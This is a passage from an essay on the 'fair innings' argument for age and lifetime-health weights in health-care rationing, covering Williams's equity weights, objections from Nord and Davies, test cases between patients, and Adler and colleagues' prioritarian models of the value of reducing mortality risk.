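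People will give different answers, and Williams wanted the agency to follow the median person, who is always on the winning side in a majority vote. Nobody can hold a referendum on every treatment, so the agency would use surveys to find the median person's view of inequalities between classes, sexes, regions, ethnic groups and generations. It would then publish the resulting equity weights as its policy. Earlier in his career, according to Sugden, Williams had thought decision-makers should use their own judgement to make such valuations. He now wanted them to be guided by the people affected.

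One objection is that the median person may be wrong. Williams noticed that ethicists who distrust opinion polls usually bring up capital punishment. He replied that nobody may disregard a vote merely because they reject the principle behind it, and that anyone who dislikes the prevailing view should try to change people's minds. This is a reasonable account of who has the authority to decide, but a less convincing reason to think the resulting weights are fair, particularly to a minority. If the median person cared little about the health of an unpopular ethnic group, Williams's procedure alone would give the agency no reason to reject a low weight for that group.

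Other critics said the whole approach lacked humanity because it treats people as mere statistics. Williams replied that it bothered him that people could show enormous concern for one identified sufferer and hardly any for a hundred anonymous people in the same condition. The statistics represent real people with names, addresses and worried families, and he thought education should instil what he called "statistical compassion". He compared equity weights to the principles courts use in sentencing, which are also numerical and which people accept because the alternative is arbitrary treatment.

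This is a good argument for counting people whom nobody has met, but it does not favour any particular set of weights. A QALY maximiser who gives every anonymous patient the same weight could make the same argument.

### Severity and relative gains

Erik Nord, a Norwegian researcher on priority setting, and Magnus Johannesson, a Swedish economist, each favoured a different way of adjusting QALYs. Williams replied to both in *The 'fair innings argument' deserves a fairer hearing!* (Williams, 2001).

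Nord's alternative is to give priority by severity, meaning how ill patients are now and how badly they will fare without treatment. In *Concerns for the worse off* (Nord, 2005), he observes that Williams's approach counts both of these and past suffering as well. The two approaches therefore differ over two 40-year-olds with the same illness and prognosis, one of whom has been ill since childhood. Williams would favour that patient, while Nord's approach gives neither priority. Nord does not find it unreasonable to count past suffering, but he thinks that neither ethical theory nor surveys give much indication of how much it should count.

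Nord's main objection is about illnesses that do not kill. He splits the fair innings argument into a claim to an equal innings and a claim to a sufficient one. Once the argument covers quality of life, the claim to a sufficient innings implies that young people should have priority over old people for pain relief and help with everyday functioning. Suppose a man of 20 and a man of 80 have equally bad back pain, and a treatment would relieve either for a year. With the weights in the table, the older man's relief counts about a tenth less at an exponent of 1, and 29 per cent less at an exponent of 3. Nord says that favouring the young in this way conflicts with moral intuitions and with official guidelines in Norway and Sweden.

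The objection is strong. Many people who accept that a scarce liver should go to a man of 20 rather than a man of 80 would not accept that the older man's pain matters less. Williams could reply that an old man who has been in pain for decades may well have a weight above 1, so the rule does not neglect the old as such. But that reply does not cover someone who was healthy until 79. Williams also has no obvious reason to exempt pain relief, since he counts quality and length of life in the same units.

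Age still affects the calculation, however, if severity includes the health that patients will lose in future. A permanent disability is then more severe in someone who has sixty years to live with it than in someone who has six. Severity would be the same for both only if it measured just how ill people are now, but then a temporary illness could count as equally severe as a fatal one.

In *Should we aggregate relative or absolute changes in QALYs?*, Johannesson (2001) asked whether analysts should add up the QALYs people gain or the proportion by which their health improves. Oliver connects the relative version with adaptation, since someone used to poor health may benefit more from a modest improvement than someone used to good health would. Eight of his fifty respondents reasoned this way in one question, and none did in three of the others.

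How far a relative rule differs from Williams's depends on what the gain is measured against. If it is the lifetime total, five extra QALYs are a 20 per cent gain for someone who would otherwise have 25 and a 7 per cent gain for someone who would otherwise have 70. For small gains, adding up these percentages is the same as using Williams's formula with an exponent of 1. The result is quite different if the gain is measured against the QALYs a person still has to come. One extra QALY is then a 20 per cent gain for a man of 80 who expects five more, while a woman of 20 who expects fifty would need ten extra for the same percentage gain.

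The same choice of baseline arises when analysts measure losses. The Office of Health Economics in London (OHE, 2022) treats the fair innings weight as a proportional shortfall counted from birth, the share of a full lifetime's health that a patient will miss. In its example, a lifetime in full health comes to 82.5 QALYs. A healthy person who dies at 20 misses 76 per cent of that, and one who dies at 80 misses 3 per cent. A proportional shortfall counted from the present would be 100 per cent for both, because each loses all their remaining health. That measure is closer to Harris's anti-ageist argument, on which everyone's remaining life matters equally, than to the fair innings argument.

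### Men and women

Women live longer than men in most developed countries, so the formula gives women lower weights. Applied literally, it would require a health service to prioritise a man over a woman of the same age and class when both would gain equally.

Measuring quality as well as length of life does not remove the problem. Williams noted in 2001 that women have slightly more pain and disability than men, which narrows the gap but leaves a marked difference in their favour. Tsuchiya and Williams (2005), in *A "fair innings" between the sexes*, add that in many statistics women in the lowest social class live at least as long as men in the highest. *The Social Distribution of Health*, a later estimate for England, makes the problem look smaller, putting the difference between the sexes at one QALY at birth, compared with nearly twelve between socioeconomic groups. At an exponent of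 1, one QALY in seventy changes the weight by less than 2 per cent. Many people would still think a small weight against women wrong in principle.

The public does not seem to want a weight based on sex. In a survey described in Tsuchiya and Dolan's chapter in Mason and Towse, the median respondent would have given up one year of average life expectancy to reduce a five-year gap in life expectancy between men in the highest and lowest social classes. When the same people were asked about an equally large gap between women and men, the median respondent would have given up nothing.

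Williams and Tsuchiya considered six arguments about whether the gap between the sexes is unfair, and gave most attention to the argument that inequalities in health shouldn't be judged in isolation. Women have on average had less income, education and opportunity than men. If what matters is how well people's lives go overall, men may not be worse off, even though they die sooner. Testing this would require a single measure that combines health with those other goods. Williams and Tsuchiya tried to build on the Gender-related Development Index, a supplement to the Human Development Index, but found it inadequate. They concluded that most countries do not, on the face of it, give men a fair innings in health, but that the question about overall well-being remained open.

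The survey might have been enough by the standard Williams set in 2001, under which the agency should not weight by sex if the median person would sacrifice nothing to close the gap. But that answer abandons the claim that lifetime health is what people are owed. The appeal to well-being keeps the principle of a fair innings but applies it to well-being instead of health, and nobody yet has a measure of well-being that would do this. It would also reopen the comparison between young and old, because someone who has lived a long and healthy life may still have had a poor or unhappy one.

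Tsuchiya and Dolan also note that people in the lowest social class have fewer opportunities as well as worse health, so respondents who would give up a year to help them may be responding to both. If so, a weight derived from their answers overstates the public's concern about health alone.

The overstatement could be large. If two groups of equal size have Williams's life expectancies of 78 and 73, and people would give up a full year of average life expectancy to eliminate the gap, the exponent is about 27 and an extra year counts roughly six times as much in the worse-off group. Applied to the expected totals in the table, the same exponent would make a QALY for a man of 80 worth about a twentieth of a QALY for a man of 20, which the people who answered the question about class were not asked to agree to.

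An agency could avoid this by asking separately about class, age, sex and responsibility for one's own illness, as the survey did. It would then have a separate weight for each but, as Tsuchiya and Dolan point out, it would still not know what to do about a patient who is poor, old and partly to blame for his condition.

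## Test cases: where intuitions support the argument and where they do not

Philosophers test principles like these on hypothetical choices between patients. If a principle implies a choice that almost nobody can accept, that is a reason to doubt it, unless a defender can explain the reaction away. A choice that people do accept is weaker evidence for the principle, because several principles may imply the same choice.

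### Equal gains at 20 and 70

Bognar's case is the best evidence for the fair innings argument. Both patients would gain ten years, but the 20-year-old seems to have the better claim. If she does, QALY maximisation and Harris's anti-ageist argument are both incomplete.

A QALY maximiser might reply that youth is only a tie-breaker. We can test this by supposing that the older patient would gain eleven years and the younger still ten. If youth only breaks ties, the drug should now go to the 70-year-old. Anyone who still gives it to the 20-year-old believes that fairness can outweigh a year of healthy life. Increasing the older patient's gain until they choose the 70-year-old instead would show how much fairness matters to them.

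The case is less informative about other ages. Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, points out that choosing a young patient over an old one is consistent with either raising the priority of the young or lowering that of the old. To tell these policies apart, one would also have to ask about a 45-year-old, who would rank equally with a 70-year-old under the first policy and with a 20-year-old under the second. A reaction to patients fifty years apart also leaves open whether the younger should come first when they are only five years apart, as the broad principle that Adler and colleagues call "fair innings" implies.

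In 2008 Bognar himself examined two defences of age weights: the efficiency defence, used for the age weights in the first DALYs, and the equity defence, which is the fair innings argument. He concluded that nobody had worked out either satisfactorily. His later proposal is prioritarian. Davies, in his earlier article, describes it as measuring what patients have had by the years they have lived. It applies at every age, so it does not single out the very old.

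### A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30

Another case counts against giving priority to people who have lived fewer years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) imagines a 10-year-old boy and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition. Both will die at 30 without a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom finds it implausible that the boy has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. He thinks their claims are equal or, if not, that the 20-year-old's is stronger.

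Whoever gets the therapy will die at 50, and the other will die at 30. A weight based on years already lived compares 10 with 20 and, at an exponent of 1, counts the boy's benefit double. A weight based on total lifespan treats them equally, because each would live 30 years without the therapy. Kamm's measure of need also treats them equally. The case therefore counts against weighting by years already lived, but not against weighting by total lifespan.

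Bognar's case does not distinguish between these two measures. His patients will die very soon without the drug, so the years they have already lived are all the years they will get.

Both patients in Bostrom's case would live their extra years between the ages of 30 and 50, so it makes no difference whether years at some ages are worth more than years at others.

The boy will survive childhood with or without the therapy, which weakens the argument for favouring him because children deserve special protection. The case for the 20-year-old is stronger. She has only ten years in which a second dose might become available, while he has twenty. Discounting also favours her, because her extra years start ten years sooner. At NICE's discount rate of 3.5 per cent, they are worth about 1.4 times as much as his.

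If total lifespan is the right measure, "youngest first" is a poor summary of the fair innings argument. Suppose that without treatment a 40-year-old woman will die at 45 and a 25-year-old man will die at 60, and that treatment would give either of them ten more years. She would have the shorter life without treatment, so she should come first even though she is older.

### Just below the threshold, and far above it

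A strict threshold at 70 produces odd results. Suppose two patients, aged 69 and 71, will die this month without treatment. The 69-year-old comes first, even if he would gain two years and the 71-year-old would gain twenty. Yet patients aged 72 and 98 have equal claims, because both have had their innings. It is hard to believe that a two-year age difference matters so much in the first case and that a 26-year difference does not matter at all in the second.

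A gradual weight avoids both results. With an exponent of 1, and assuming full health so far, a small gain counts 3 per cent more for the 69-year-old than for the 71-year-old, and 36 per cent more for the 72-year-old than for the 98-year-old.

Davies repeats a harder case from Bognar and the philosopher Iwao Hirose. A treatment could give either one more year to a 69-year-old or forty-nine more years to a 20-year-old. The 20-year-old would still die at 69, so anyone who cares only about how many people reach 70 must treat the 69-year-old. Neither efficiency nor equity supports that choice. Davies suspects that even supporters of the complete lives system would reject it, despite their stated aim of achieving complete lives.

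Defenders of a threshold can reply that institutions need simple rules. Nobody thinks people become wise enough to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but the law has to set some age. This reasonably defends a cut-off as an approximation, but it does not show that anything morally important happens at 70.

Harris's looser rule handles the patients of 69 and 71 better, since reasonable people would not agree that only one of them is nearing old age. But Davies describes a paradox for any rule that gives priority only when the age gap is large. Suppose patients aged 30, 48 and 65 need the same bed. The rule calls for a coin toss between the 30-year-old and the 48-year-old, and between the 48-year-old and the 65-year-old, but clearly puts the 30-year-old before the 65-year-old. A lottery among all three gives the 65-year-old a chance of beating the 30-year-old. Excluding the 65-year-old treats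 him as having a weaker claim than the 48-year-old, which the rule denies.

Gradual weights rank all three consistently. They are awkward in near-ties, such as when patients of 30 and 31 would gain equally and one year's difference in age decides who lives. A health service could soften this by running a lottery with unequal odds. If chances were proportional to the weights at an exponent of 1, the 30-year-old would have about a 51 per cent chance against the 31-year-old. In a lottery among the patients of 30, 48 and 65, the chances would be about 48, 30 and 22 per cent.

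### Old people who have had hard lives

Even a gradual age weight is unfair if age is a poor measure of how much good a person has had in life. The philosopher Christine Overall raised this problem in a debate about technologies that might greatly lengthen human lives. Critics had said these technologies would unjustly favour people who are already old. Overall replied that they wrongly assumed only the young have yet to enjoy the good things in life. Many old people have missed out too, often because of sexism, racism or discrimination against disabled people.

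Davies extends her point to health care. In his example, one person's health is worth 0.95 QALYs a year on average and another's is worth 0.6 from birth. The difference is only 0.35 QALYs after one year, but by the age of 90 the healthier person has had 85.5 QALYs and the other 54. The healthier person passed 54 QALYs at the age of 57.

Suppose a treatment would give five years in full health to either a man of 66 with the better average quality of life or a woman of 85 with the worse one. Under a rule based on age, the man would get it. But he has had 62.7 QALYs and she has had 51, so the reasoning that favoured Bognar's 20-year-old favours her.

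Williams's lifetime totals would also favour the woman, provided the agency calculated them from her own history rather than the average for her class or sex.

Old people vary widely, which is also a problem for the idea that 70 years is enough. Davies asks whose lives are supposed to be complete by then. If 70 is when the average person has had enough well-being, many people of 70 have not had enough. If it is when even the worst-off have had enough, most people had enough long before. One could define a complete life by particular experiences, such as seeing one's grandchildren grow up, but some people never want grandchildren. Hospitals also cannot ask every patient whether their life feels complete.

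The objection's seriousness depends on the ages involved and on whether one counts only health or well-being in general. A 70-year-old whose health has averaged 0.6 has had 42 QALYs, more than any 30-year-old can have had. Davies wrote at 34 that if he died that day, he would not have had a worse life than some people of 70 or older. He could have had at most 34 QALYs, so in QALYs this would be true only in comparison with someone whose health had averaged less than 0.49 over 70 years. The claim is much more plausible for well-being in general, which is harder to measure. For health alone, age is a fairly good guide to which patient has had more when they are fifty years apart, but a poor one when they are twenty years apart.

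Davies answers the objection that every workable rule makes mistakes by arguing that some mistakes are worse than others. The mistakes of an age limit fall on old people whose lives have been bad, adding a further disadvantage to the injustice that many of them have already suffered.

Govind Persad, who helped design the complete lives system, and Steven Joffe make the stronger reply that the most disadvantaged people often do not reach old age. They note that members of minorities made up 78 per cent of the Americans under 21 who died of COVID-19. Ignoring age would therefore also harm disadvantaged people, because more of them would die young. Davies accepts that this may justify priority for young patients, but insists that disadvantage can make a life worse without shortening it. The disagreement is partly about facts, because an age rule could help disadvantaged people in a country where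 many of them die young but harm them in a country where most survive to a poor old age.

Davies concludes that if age should count at all, it should count in favour of children. Even the healthier person in his example has had only 1.9 QALYs by age two, far fewer than almost any old person, however hard that person's life has been. He would set the upper age for priority fairly low, because people's lives already differ a good deal by age 20. A health service could then spend more on diseases that kill children and give children extra weight in emergencies, while ignoring age among adults.

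This policy would give no preference to the 20-year-old in Bognar's case if its upper limit were below 20. That need not contradict the intuition about her, because Bognar stipulates that his patients differ only in age, whereas a real hospital rarely knows how well its patients' lives have gone.

### Newborns, small children and adolescents

Giving priority to children does not settle which children should come first. Solberg and Gamlund imagine six groups of a thousand: fetuses at 20 weeks, infants, and people aged 5, 15, 30 and 70. Anyone saved will live to 86, and the others will die soon. The choice between the groups aged 30 and 70 is easy because the 30-year-olds have had fewer years, would gain more, and are more likely to have dependents.

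The principles conflict when the choice is between infants and 15-year-olds. The infants have lived fewer years and would gain more. But society has invested more in the 15-year-olds, and they are in the age range the complete lives system favours. Solberg and Gamlund do not try to settle how much each consideration should count.

Intuitions also conflict. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought most people regard the death of an adolescent as worse than the death of an infant. Colleen Denny and Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in 2008 that death in childhood is particularly tragic, because children lose more years and more stages of life. A year later, Emanuel helped design the complete lives system, which ranks infants below young adults.

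Priority for short lives favours infants, in some versions to an absurd degree. Suppose a treatment could give either one more year to a week-old baby or 71 more to a 15-year-old. With an exponent of 1, Williams's formula ranks the two options by the product of the two lifetimes. Treating the baby produces lifetimes of about 1.02 and 15 years, with a product of about 15. Treating the 15-year-old produces lifetimes of about 0.02 and 86 years, with a product of less than 2, so the formula ranks one more year for the baby above 71 more for the adolescent.

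A defender could put an upper limit on the weight, so that a lifetime total close to zero does not override everything else. Another response is that the baby loses less by dying than the number of years suggests. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account supports this. On his account, how bad death is for someone depends on two things:

1. how many good years the person loses
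2. how strongly the person is connected to that future through memories, beliefs, intentions and other psychological ties.

A newborn has hardly any such ties. The future she loses is in one sense hers, but she has no plans for it and could not recognise it as her own. Solberg and Gamlund suggest that the connection grows until about age ten and is complete from then on. In their illustration, infants have a connection of 0.5, so an infant's death counts as a loss of 86 × 0.5, or 43 weighted years, compared with 71 × 1, or 71, for a 15-year-old. If the connection rose steadily from 0.5 at birth to 1 at ten, a five-year-old's loss would be 81 × 0.75, or about 61, which is less than the 15-year-old's loss but more than a 30-year-old's loss of 56.

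The 0.5 is only illustrative, and with a figure above about 0.83 the infant's loss would be greater than the 15-year-old's. The account measures only how bad death is for the person who dies. Someone who gives priority to short lives must then multiply that loss by a weight for fairness, and if the infant's weight were more than about 1.65 times the 15-year-old's, the infant would again have priority.

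The alternative is to count the full loss from the moment a person begins to exist, but it is hard to decide when that moment is. According to Solberg and Gamlund, the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures health losses worldwide in DALYs, counts a death just after birth as 86 DALYs and a death just before birth as none. They doubt that birth can make so much difference, and think that if infants' deaths count in full, stillbirths should count too. On McMahan's account, the loss increases gradually, so it does not jump at birth.

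Many people's sense that an adolescent's death is worse may come from the grief of parents and friends. We can exclude this by supposing that both patients are orphans whom nobody would miss. Anyone who still thinks that the 15-year-old loses more is relying on something like McMahan's account. Solberg and Gamlund object to the view that death is bad only because of the loss to others, since it would leave much less reason to save either orphan.

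The lower figure for infants applies only when they would otherwise die as infants. If a vaccine given at birth prevents a disease that kills at 20, the person it saves will be an adult with a full stake in the future, so it would be a mistake to halve the benefit because she was a baby when she got the vaccine.

### The old person who wants to live

A woman of 80 and a man of 30 enjoy their lives equally and want equally to go on living. Both will die this week without a treatment that would give either of them five good years. Harris, quoted by Wagland, wrote that while dying is always a misfortune for someone who wants to live, "it is not a tragedy to die in old age". Rivlin, the critic of age rationing whom Huesch answered, rejects this distinction. The woman would lose exactly as much as the man, even if her loss is called a mere misfortune.

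Old people seem to value their lives highly even when they are ill. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That implies a health weight of at least 0.92 for their current condition. People who made decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance. When asked again a year later, the survivors were willing to give up even less time.

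These answers undermine arguments that put the young first by assuming late life is worth little to the people living it. The fair innings argument does not need that assumption, because its supporters can agree that five years would be worth just as much to the woman of 80 and still say that the man of 30 has a stronger claim because he has had so much less life. Basing priority on how much patients want to live would also have unwelcome results, since a shy or depressed patient of 20 could lose the treatment to a more enthusiastic patient of 90.

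The fair innings argument still faces the charge of ageism. In *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a study in which members of the public discussed who should get treatment, participants rejected the principle as arbitrary and unfair. Some pointed out that old people still contribute to society and many start new projects once they retire. According to *Systemising triage*, a review of pandemic guidelines, Spain's health ministry rejected the principle as a violation of equal human dignity.

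The point about new projects is a good objection to the assumption that a life is finished at 70, but it does not address how much life each patient has had. The appeal to dignity is harder to assess, because treating people as equals might mean giving every patient the same chance of treatment, which would require a lottery. It might also mean giving everyone's whole life equal importance, which would give the person facing the shortest life a special claim. A lottery between Bognar's two patients treats them as equals in the first sense, but half the time it gives the ten years to the patient who has already lived fifty years longer.

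Davies's argument makes the usual answer to the charge of ageism, that everyone who is old now was young once, less convincing. A 75-year-old woman whom doctors neglected throughout her youth because of her race did not get priority when she was young, and an age limit would now give her the lowest priority. The charge is therefore strongest against age limits that ignore people's histories. It is weaker against giving weight to lifetime health, which could put her ahead of a healthier, younger patient.

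The table sets out which patient each principle favours in the main cases, before any discounting.

| Case | Likely reaction | Most QALYs | Most people reaching 70 | Fewest years already lived | Least lifetime health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 or 70, ten years each | The 20-year-old | No preference | No preference | The 20-year-old | The 20-year-old |
| Aged 10 or 20, both living to 50 instead of 30 | Equal claims | No preference | No preference | The 10-year-old | No preference |
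| 49 years at age 20 or one year at 69 | The 20-year-old | The 20-year-old | The 69-year-old | The 20-year-old | The 20-year-old |
| Aged 69 or 71, five years each | Nearly equal claims | No preference | The 69-year-old | The 69-year-old, slightly | The 69-year-old, slightly |
| Healthy man of 66 or long-ill woman of 85, five years each | The woman | No preference | The man | The man | The woman |
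| Newborn or 15-year-old, either living to 86 | Disputed | The newborn | No preference | The newborn | The newborn |
| Aged 30 or 80, equally keen to live, five years each | Disputed | No preference | No preference | The 30-year-old | The 30-year-old |

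## Formal models: what follows from giving priority to shorter lives

A gradual weight handles most of these cases better than a threshold does, and support for it need not rest only on liking its answers. Economists already use general theories of how to add up well-being to study taxation and climate policy. Adler and colleagues proved that such a theory implies a preference for the young if it gives priority to people whose whole lives go worse.

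### Adding up whole lives

Their model divides a life into periods, such as years, up to some maximum. Each year that a person lives through adds some utility, a number for how good the year is for her, which in this model depends only on her income. A year that she does not live to complete adds nothing. If she lives for s years, her lifetime utility is the sum:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₛ

The general model also allows for discounting later years. It assumes that every year lived has positive utility, so surviving is always better than dying.

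A utilitarian ranks policies by the sum of everyone's lifetime utility:

W = U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N

A prioritarian first applies a function g to each person's lifetime utility, and then adds up the results:

W = g(U₁) + g(U₂) + … + g(U_N)

The function g is concave, meaning here that it always rises, but less and less steeply. An extra unit of utility therefore always adds something to the total, and it adds more when it goes to someone who has had little.

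Bognar's two patients make a simple illustration, though the numbers that follow are not from Adler and colleagues. Suppose every year has a utility of 1, so that lifetime utility is just the number of years lived. The drug moves one life from 20 years to 30, or the other from 70 to 80. If g is the square root, the two gains are:

√30 − √20 = 5.477 − 4.472 = 1.005

√80 − √70 = 8.944 − 8.367 = 0.578

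The younger patient's ten years count about 1.7 times as much. If g is the natural logarithm, the gains are:

ln 30 − ln 20 = 3.401 − 2.996 = 0.405

ln 80 − ln 70 = 4.382 − 4.248 = 0.134

Now they count about three times as much.

Both functions belong to the Atkinson family, in which a single number, γ, sets how strongly g favours the worse off. γ has the same role as the exponent in Williams's formula. The table extends the illustration to four values of γ.

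| g(U) | γ | Value of 20 to 30, relative to 70 to 80 | Years the 70-year-old must gain for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| U (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| √U | 0.5 | 1.7 | 18 |
| ln U | 1 | 3.0 | 35 |
| −1/U | 2 | 9.3 | No number is enough |

The last entry is correct. When g is −1/U, extending a life from 20 years to 30 raises g by 1/20 − 1/30, or 0.0167. The older patient starts at −1/70, and g always stays below zero, so any extension, however long, would add less than 1/70, or 0.0143. This limit makes little difference to real patients of 70, but it would matter a great deal if people could live for 1,400 years.

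### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments often decide whether to spend money on reducing small risks to many people, for example by making roads safer, but they seldom choose which of two people gets a drug. They usually make these spending decisions using benefit-cost analysis, which adds up what each person would be willing to pay for a policy. It values reductions in the risk of death using the value of a statistical life (VSL).

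*What should we spend to save lives in a pandemic?* describes the value of a statistical life (VSL) as a conversion factor between risk and money. Someone with a VSL of $7 million would pay about $7 to reduce her risk of dying by one in a million, and about $70 to reduce it by one in 100,000. If a million people each paid $7 for the one-in-a-million reduction, they would spend $7 million and prevent one death on average. VSL therefore measures how people trade money against small risks, and a VSL of $7 million doesn't imply that someone would accept that sum in exchange for certain death.

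Adler and colleagues use a different quantity, the social value of risk reduction, which is the increase in W per unit of increase in one person's chance of surviving the current year. Under utilitarianism, this equals the person's expected lifetime utility if they survive the year minus their lifetime utility if they die in it. An earlier paper, *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich 2013), compared this quantity with VSL in relation to wealth and baseline risk, but it treated life as a single period and so could not address age.

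In the newer model, a person's VSL is the utilitarian value divided by the expected utility of an extra dollar to her this year. An extra dollar means less to the rich, which raises their VSL. Suppose two women have the same survival chances, but one earns $20,000 every year and the other $100,000. In their simulation, Adler and colleagues take the utility of a year to be the natural logarithm of income in thousands of dollars, which is 3.0 for the first woman and 4.6 for the second. Saving the richer woman therefore adds about 1.5 times as much utility. But an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much to her, so her VSL is 7.7 times as high.

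The same division can favour the old. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old follow the same career, which pays $20,000 at 25 and $80,000 at 55, and a safety measure would add the same amount to each person's expected lifetime utility. Ignoring small differences in their chances of surviving the year, the 55-year-old's VSL is four times the 25-year-old's. Benefit-cost analysis would still favour the older person even if the younger one stood to gain three times as much utility.

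### Two results about age

Adler and colleagues compared people who have the same income and the same chance of survival at each age, but who are now at different ages. They proved two results for any concave g:

1. **Priority for the Young.** If reducing the younger person's risk adds at least as much expected lifetime utility as reducing the older person's, it has a strictly higher social value.
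2. **Ratio Priority for the Young.** The social value of reducing the younger person's risk, divided by that of reducing the older person's, is always greater than the same ratio under utilitarianism.

VSL has neither property. Ratio Priority implies the other because it also covers cases where the older person would gain more. Suppose Bognar's 70-year-old would gain 25 years and the 20-year-old still ten. A utilitarian counts the younger patient's gain as 0.4 of the older one's, but with the square root it counts as 0.73. The older patient still gets the drug, but by a narrower margin.

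The results hold because the older person has already lived through every year that the younger one has, and more. If both died now, the younger would have the lower lifetime total, and adding the same amount to a lower total raises g by more.

Utilitarians often favour the young too, but not always. If income rises steeply enough with age, saving a 55-year-old who is already in her best-paid years can add more expected utility than saving a 25-year-old who might die before reaching hers. Ratio Priority still holds in that case, though the older person may come first overall.

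The proof does not refer to a normal lifespan, and the function g does not bend sharply at 70. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* treats fair innings as a sufficiency view, concerned with whether people get enough life, and cites the intuition that five more years for a 40-year-old are worth more than six for a 70-year-old. That intuition does not require a threshold, because a smooth g can give the same ranking. If g is the square root, the gain is 0.384 for the younger patient and 0.351 for the older, and the difference is larger if g is the logarithm.

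The model also partly answers Overall's and Davies's complaint about old people who have had hard lives. Suppose two women of 70 have the same prospects, but one was much poorer in middle age. Her past poverty doesn't change her VSL or the utilitarian value of saving her, but it raises the prioritarian value because her lifetime total is lower. But the model counts only income, so it leaves out hardship caused by illness, or by discrimination that did not affect her pay.

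### Expected lives and actual lives

So far each lifespan has been certain, but in practice policies change people's chances, and there are two main ways to apply g when outcomes are uncertain. Ex ante prioritarians calculate each person's expected lifetime utility, apply g to it, and add up the results across people. Ex post prioritarians apply g to the lifetime utility of each possible outcome for a person, average the results weighted by probability, and then add up across people.

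Adler (2024), in *Social welfare functions and health policy*, gives an example with two women, Lillian and Maya. His numbers stand for well-being, but we can read them as years of life. Under one policy, a coin decides which of them lives to 70 and which dies at 30. Under the other, both live to 50. With the square root as g, the calculations are:

- **Ex ante:** each woman expects 50 years under either policy, so both policies score √50 + √50 = 14.14.
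- **Ex post:** the coin leads to √70 + √30 = 13.84 whichever way it lands, which is worse than 14.14.

If the second policy gives each of them only 48 years, its score is 13.86. The coin then ranks higher under the ex ante method, but the equal lives still rank higher under the ex post method.

Each method has a problem. Ex post prioritarians reject the coin toss although it gives both women a longer expected life. Ex ante prioritarians accept it, knowing that they will regard either result as worse than 48 years each. Adler shows that no way of applying prioritarianism under uncertainty avoids both problems. Utilitarians avoid both because they add up the years, and 70 plus 30 is more than twice 48.

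Adler prefers the ex post method. He thinks we should choose a policy if it is certain to produce the better outcome, and he points out that at least one of the women would agree if she knew how the coin would land. He accepts that others may see the conflict as a reason to be utilitarians.

Both methods satisfy Priority for the Young and Ratio Priority for the Young, but they can differ greatly in how much priority they give. Adler and colleagues show why with a version of Bognar's case in which nobody lives beyond three periods. The younger patient has lived one period and the older two, and hardly anyone survives the third. Under the ex post method, the younger patient's extra period is worth g(2) − g(1) and the older patient's g(3) − g(2). If g is the logarithm, the younger patient's extra period is worth 1.7 times as much. Under the ex ante method, the ratio depends on how likely the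 younger patient is to survive her current period without the drug. A given reduction in risk counts 1.8 times as much for her as for the older patient if her chance is 10 per cent, but only 1.05 times as much if it is 90 per cent.

Most people who benefit from a road barrier would have survived the year anyway. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old will each live to 80 unless they die in an accident this year, and the barrier reduces their small risks equally. Death would take 60 years from the younger person and 20 from the older, so a utilitarian values protecting the younger one three times as much. An ex ante prioritarian who uses the logarithm gets a ratio barely above three, because both people can expect to live nearly 80 years. An ex post prioritarian who uses it gets 4.8, because she compares a life that ends at 20 with one that ends at 60. Williams applied his weights to expected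 lifetime totals, as in the ex ante method.

The choice also affects Harris's lotteries. Suppose two patients of 30 are about to die, and a drug would give one of them ten more years. An ex post prioritarian sees no benefit in tossing a coin, since one patient will live to 40 and the other will die at 30 in any case. An ex ante prioritarian prefers the toss, because it gives each of them an expected lifespan of 35. If one patient were 31, she would give the younger a 55% chance of the drug, so that both had an expected lifespan of 35.5. But in the first case, once the coin has landed, the winner can expect to live to 40 and the loser to 30, so by the same reasoning she should toss it again.

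### A simulation for the United States

To estimate the size of these effects, Adler and colleagues combined American incomes from 2016 with a 2014 life table. They modelled people at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of income, and assumed that each person stays at the same percentile for life. They multiplied the risk of death at each age by 1.5 for the poorest group and by 0.7 for the richest, to reflect the longer lives of the rich. They did not discount future utility, and they used values of 1 and 2 for γ.

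Within every income group, the value of reducing risk fell with age under the utilitarian sum and all four prioritarian versions (ex ante and ex post, at each value of γ). VSL fell with age only after 40. Before that, it rose with earnings in some income groups.

Income affected VSL much more than it affected the other measures. At a given age, VSL was generally more than 20 times as high at the 90th income percentile as at the 10th. For the utilitarian and prioritarian values, the ratio was between 0.5 and 3. The utilitarian value rose with income. The prioritarian values fell with income at a γ of 2 and were almost the same for rich and poor at a γ of 1.

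The near-equality at a γ of 1 follows from the logarithm. If someone who would have lived to 80 dies at 20, the loss is the logarithm of 80/20, however good each year is, because a higher income multiplies both lifetime totals by about the same factor. Adler and colleagues say that this version fits the widely held view that the young should have priority but income should not matter. The agreement is encouraging, but it partly results from choosing the logarithm.

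Adler describes a simpler simulation from 2019, with five age groups from 20 to 60 and incomes that stay constant through life. Among 60-year-olds, the utilitarian value was 2.3 times as high for the richest group as for the poorest, and VSL was 18.4 times as high. The ex post prioritarian value, at a γ of 2, decreased as income rose, and fell more steeply with age than the utilitarian value. He also calculated the highest average cost at which a safety policy would be worthwhile. When people paid in proportion to income rather than equally, that cost rose about 1.6-fold for a utilitarian and roughly doubled for a prioritarian, but did not change under benefit-cost analysis.

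American agencies avoid the steep effect of income by using one average value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. This also removes any effect of age, so preventing a death at 85 counts as much as preventing one at 25. Adler and colleagues point out that the practice is inconsistent with benefit-cost theory and with the utilitarian and prioritarian methods.

The model uses real incomes and death rates but simplifies how people live. Nobody saves or borrows, so each person consumes what she earns each year. Saving would let people spread their income over their lives, which could change how VSL varies with age. Each person's income path and survival chances at each age are also fixed from birth. Health affects only how long people live, so the simulation cannot show how a healthy year compares with a painful one. Adler lists saving, uncertain incomes and health quality among the subjects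 for further research.

The two results apply only to people who differ in nothing but age. They do not cover the earlier case of the 40-year-old woman with five years left and the 25-year-old man with thirty-five, because they face different risks. We can still put both lives into the formula, but the answer may depend on g.

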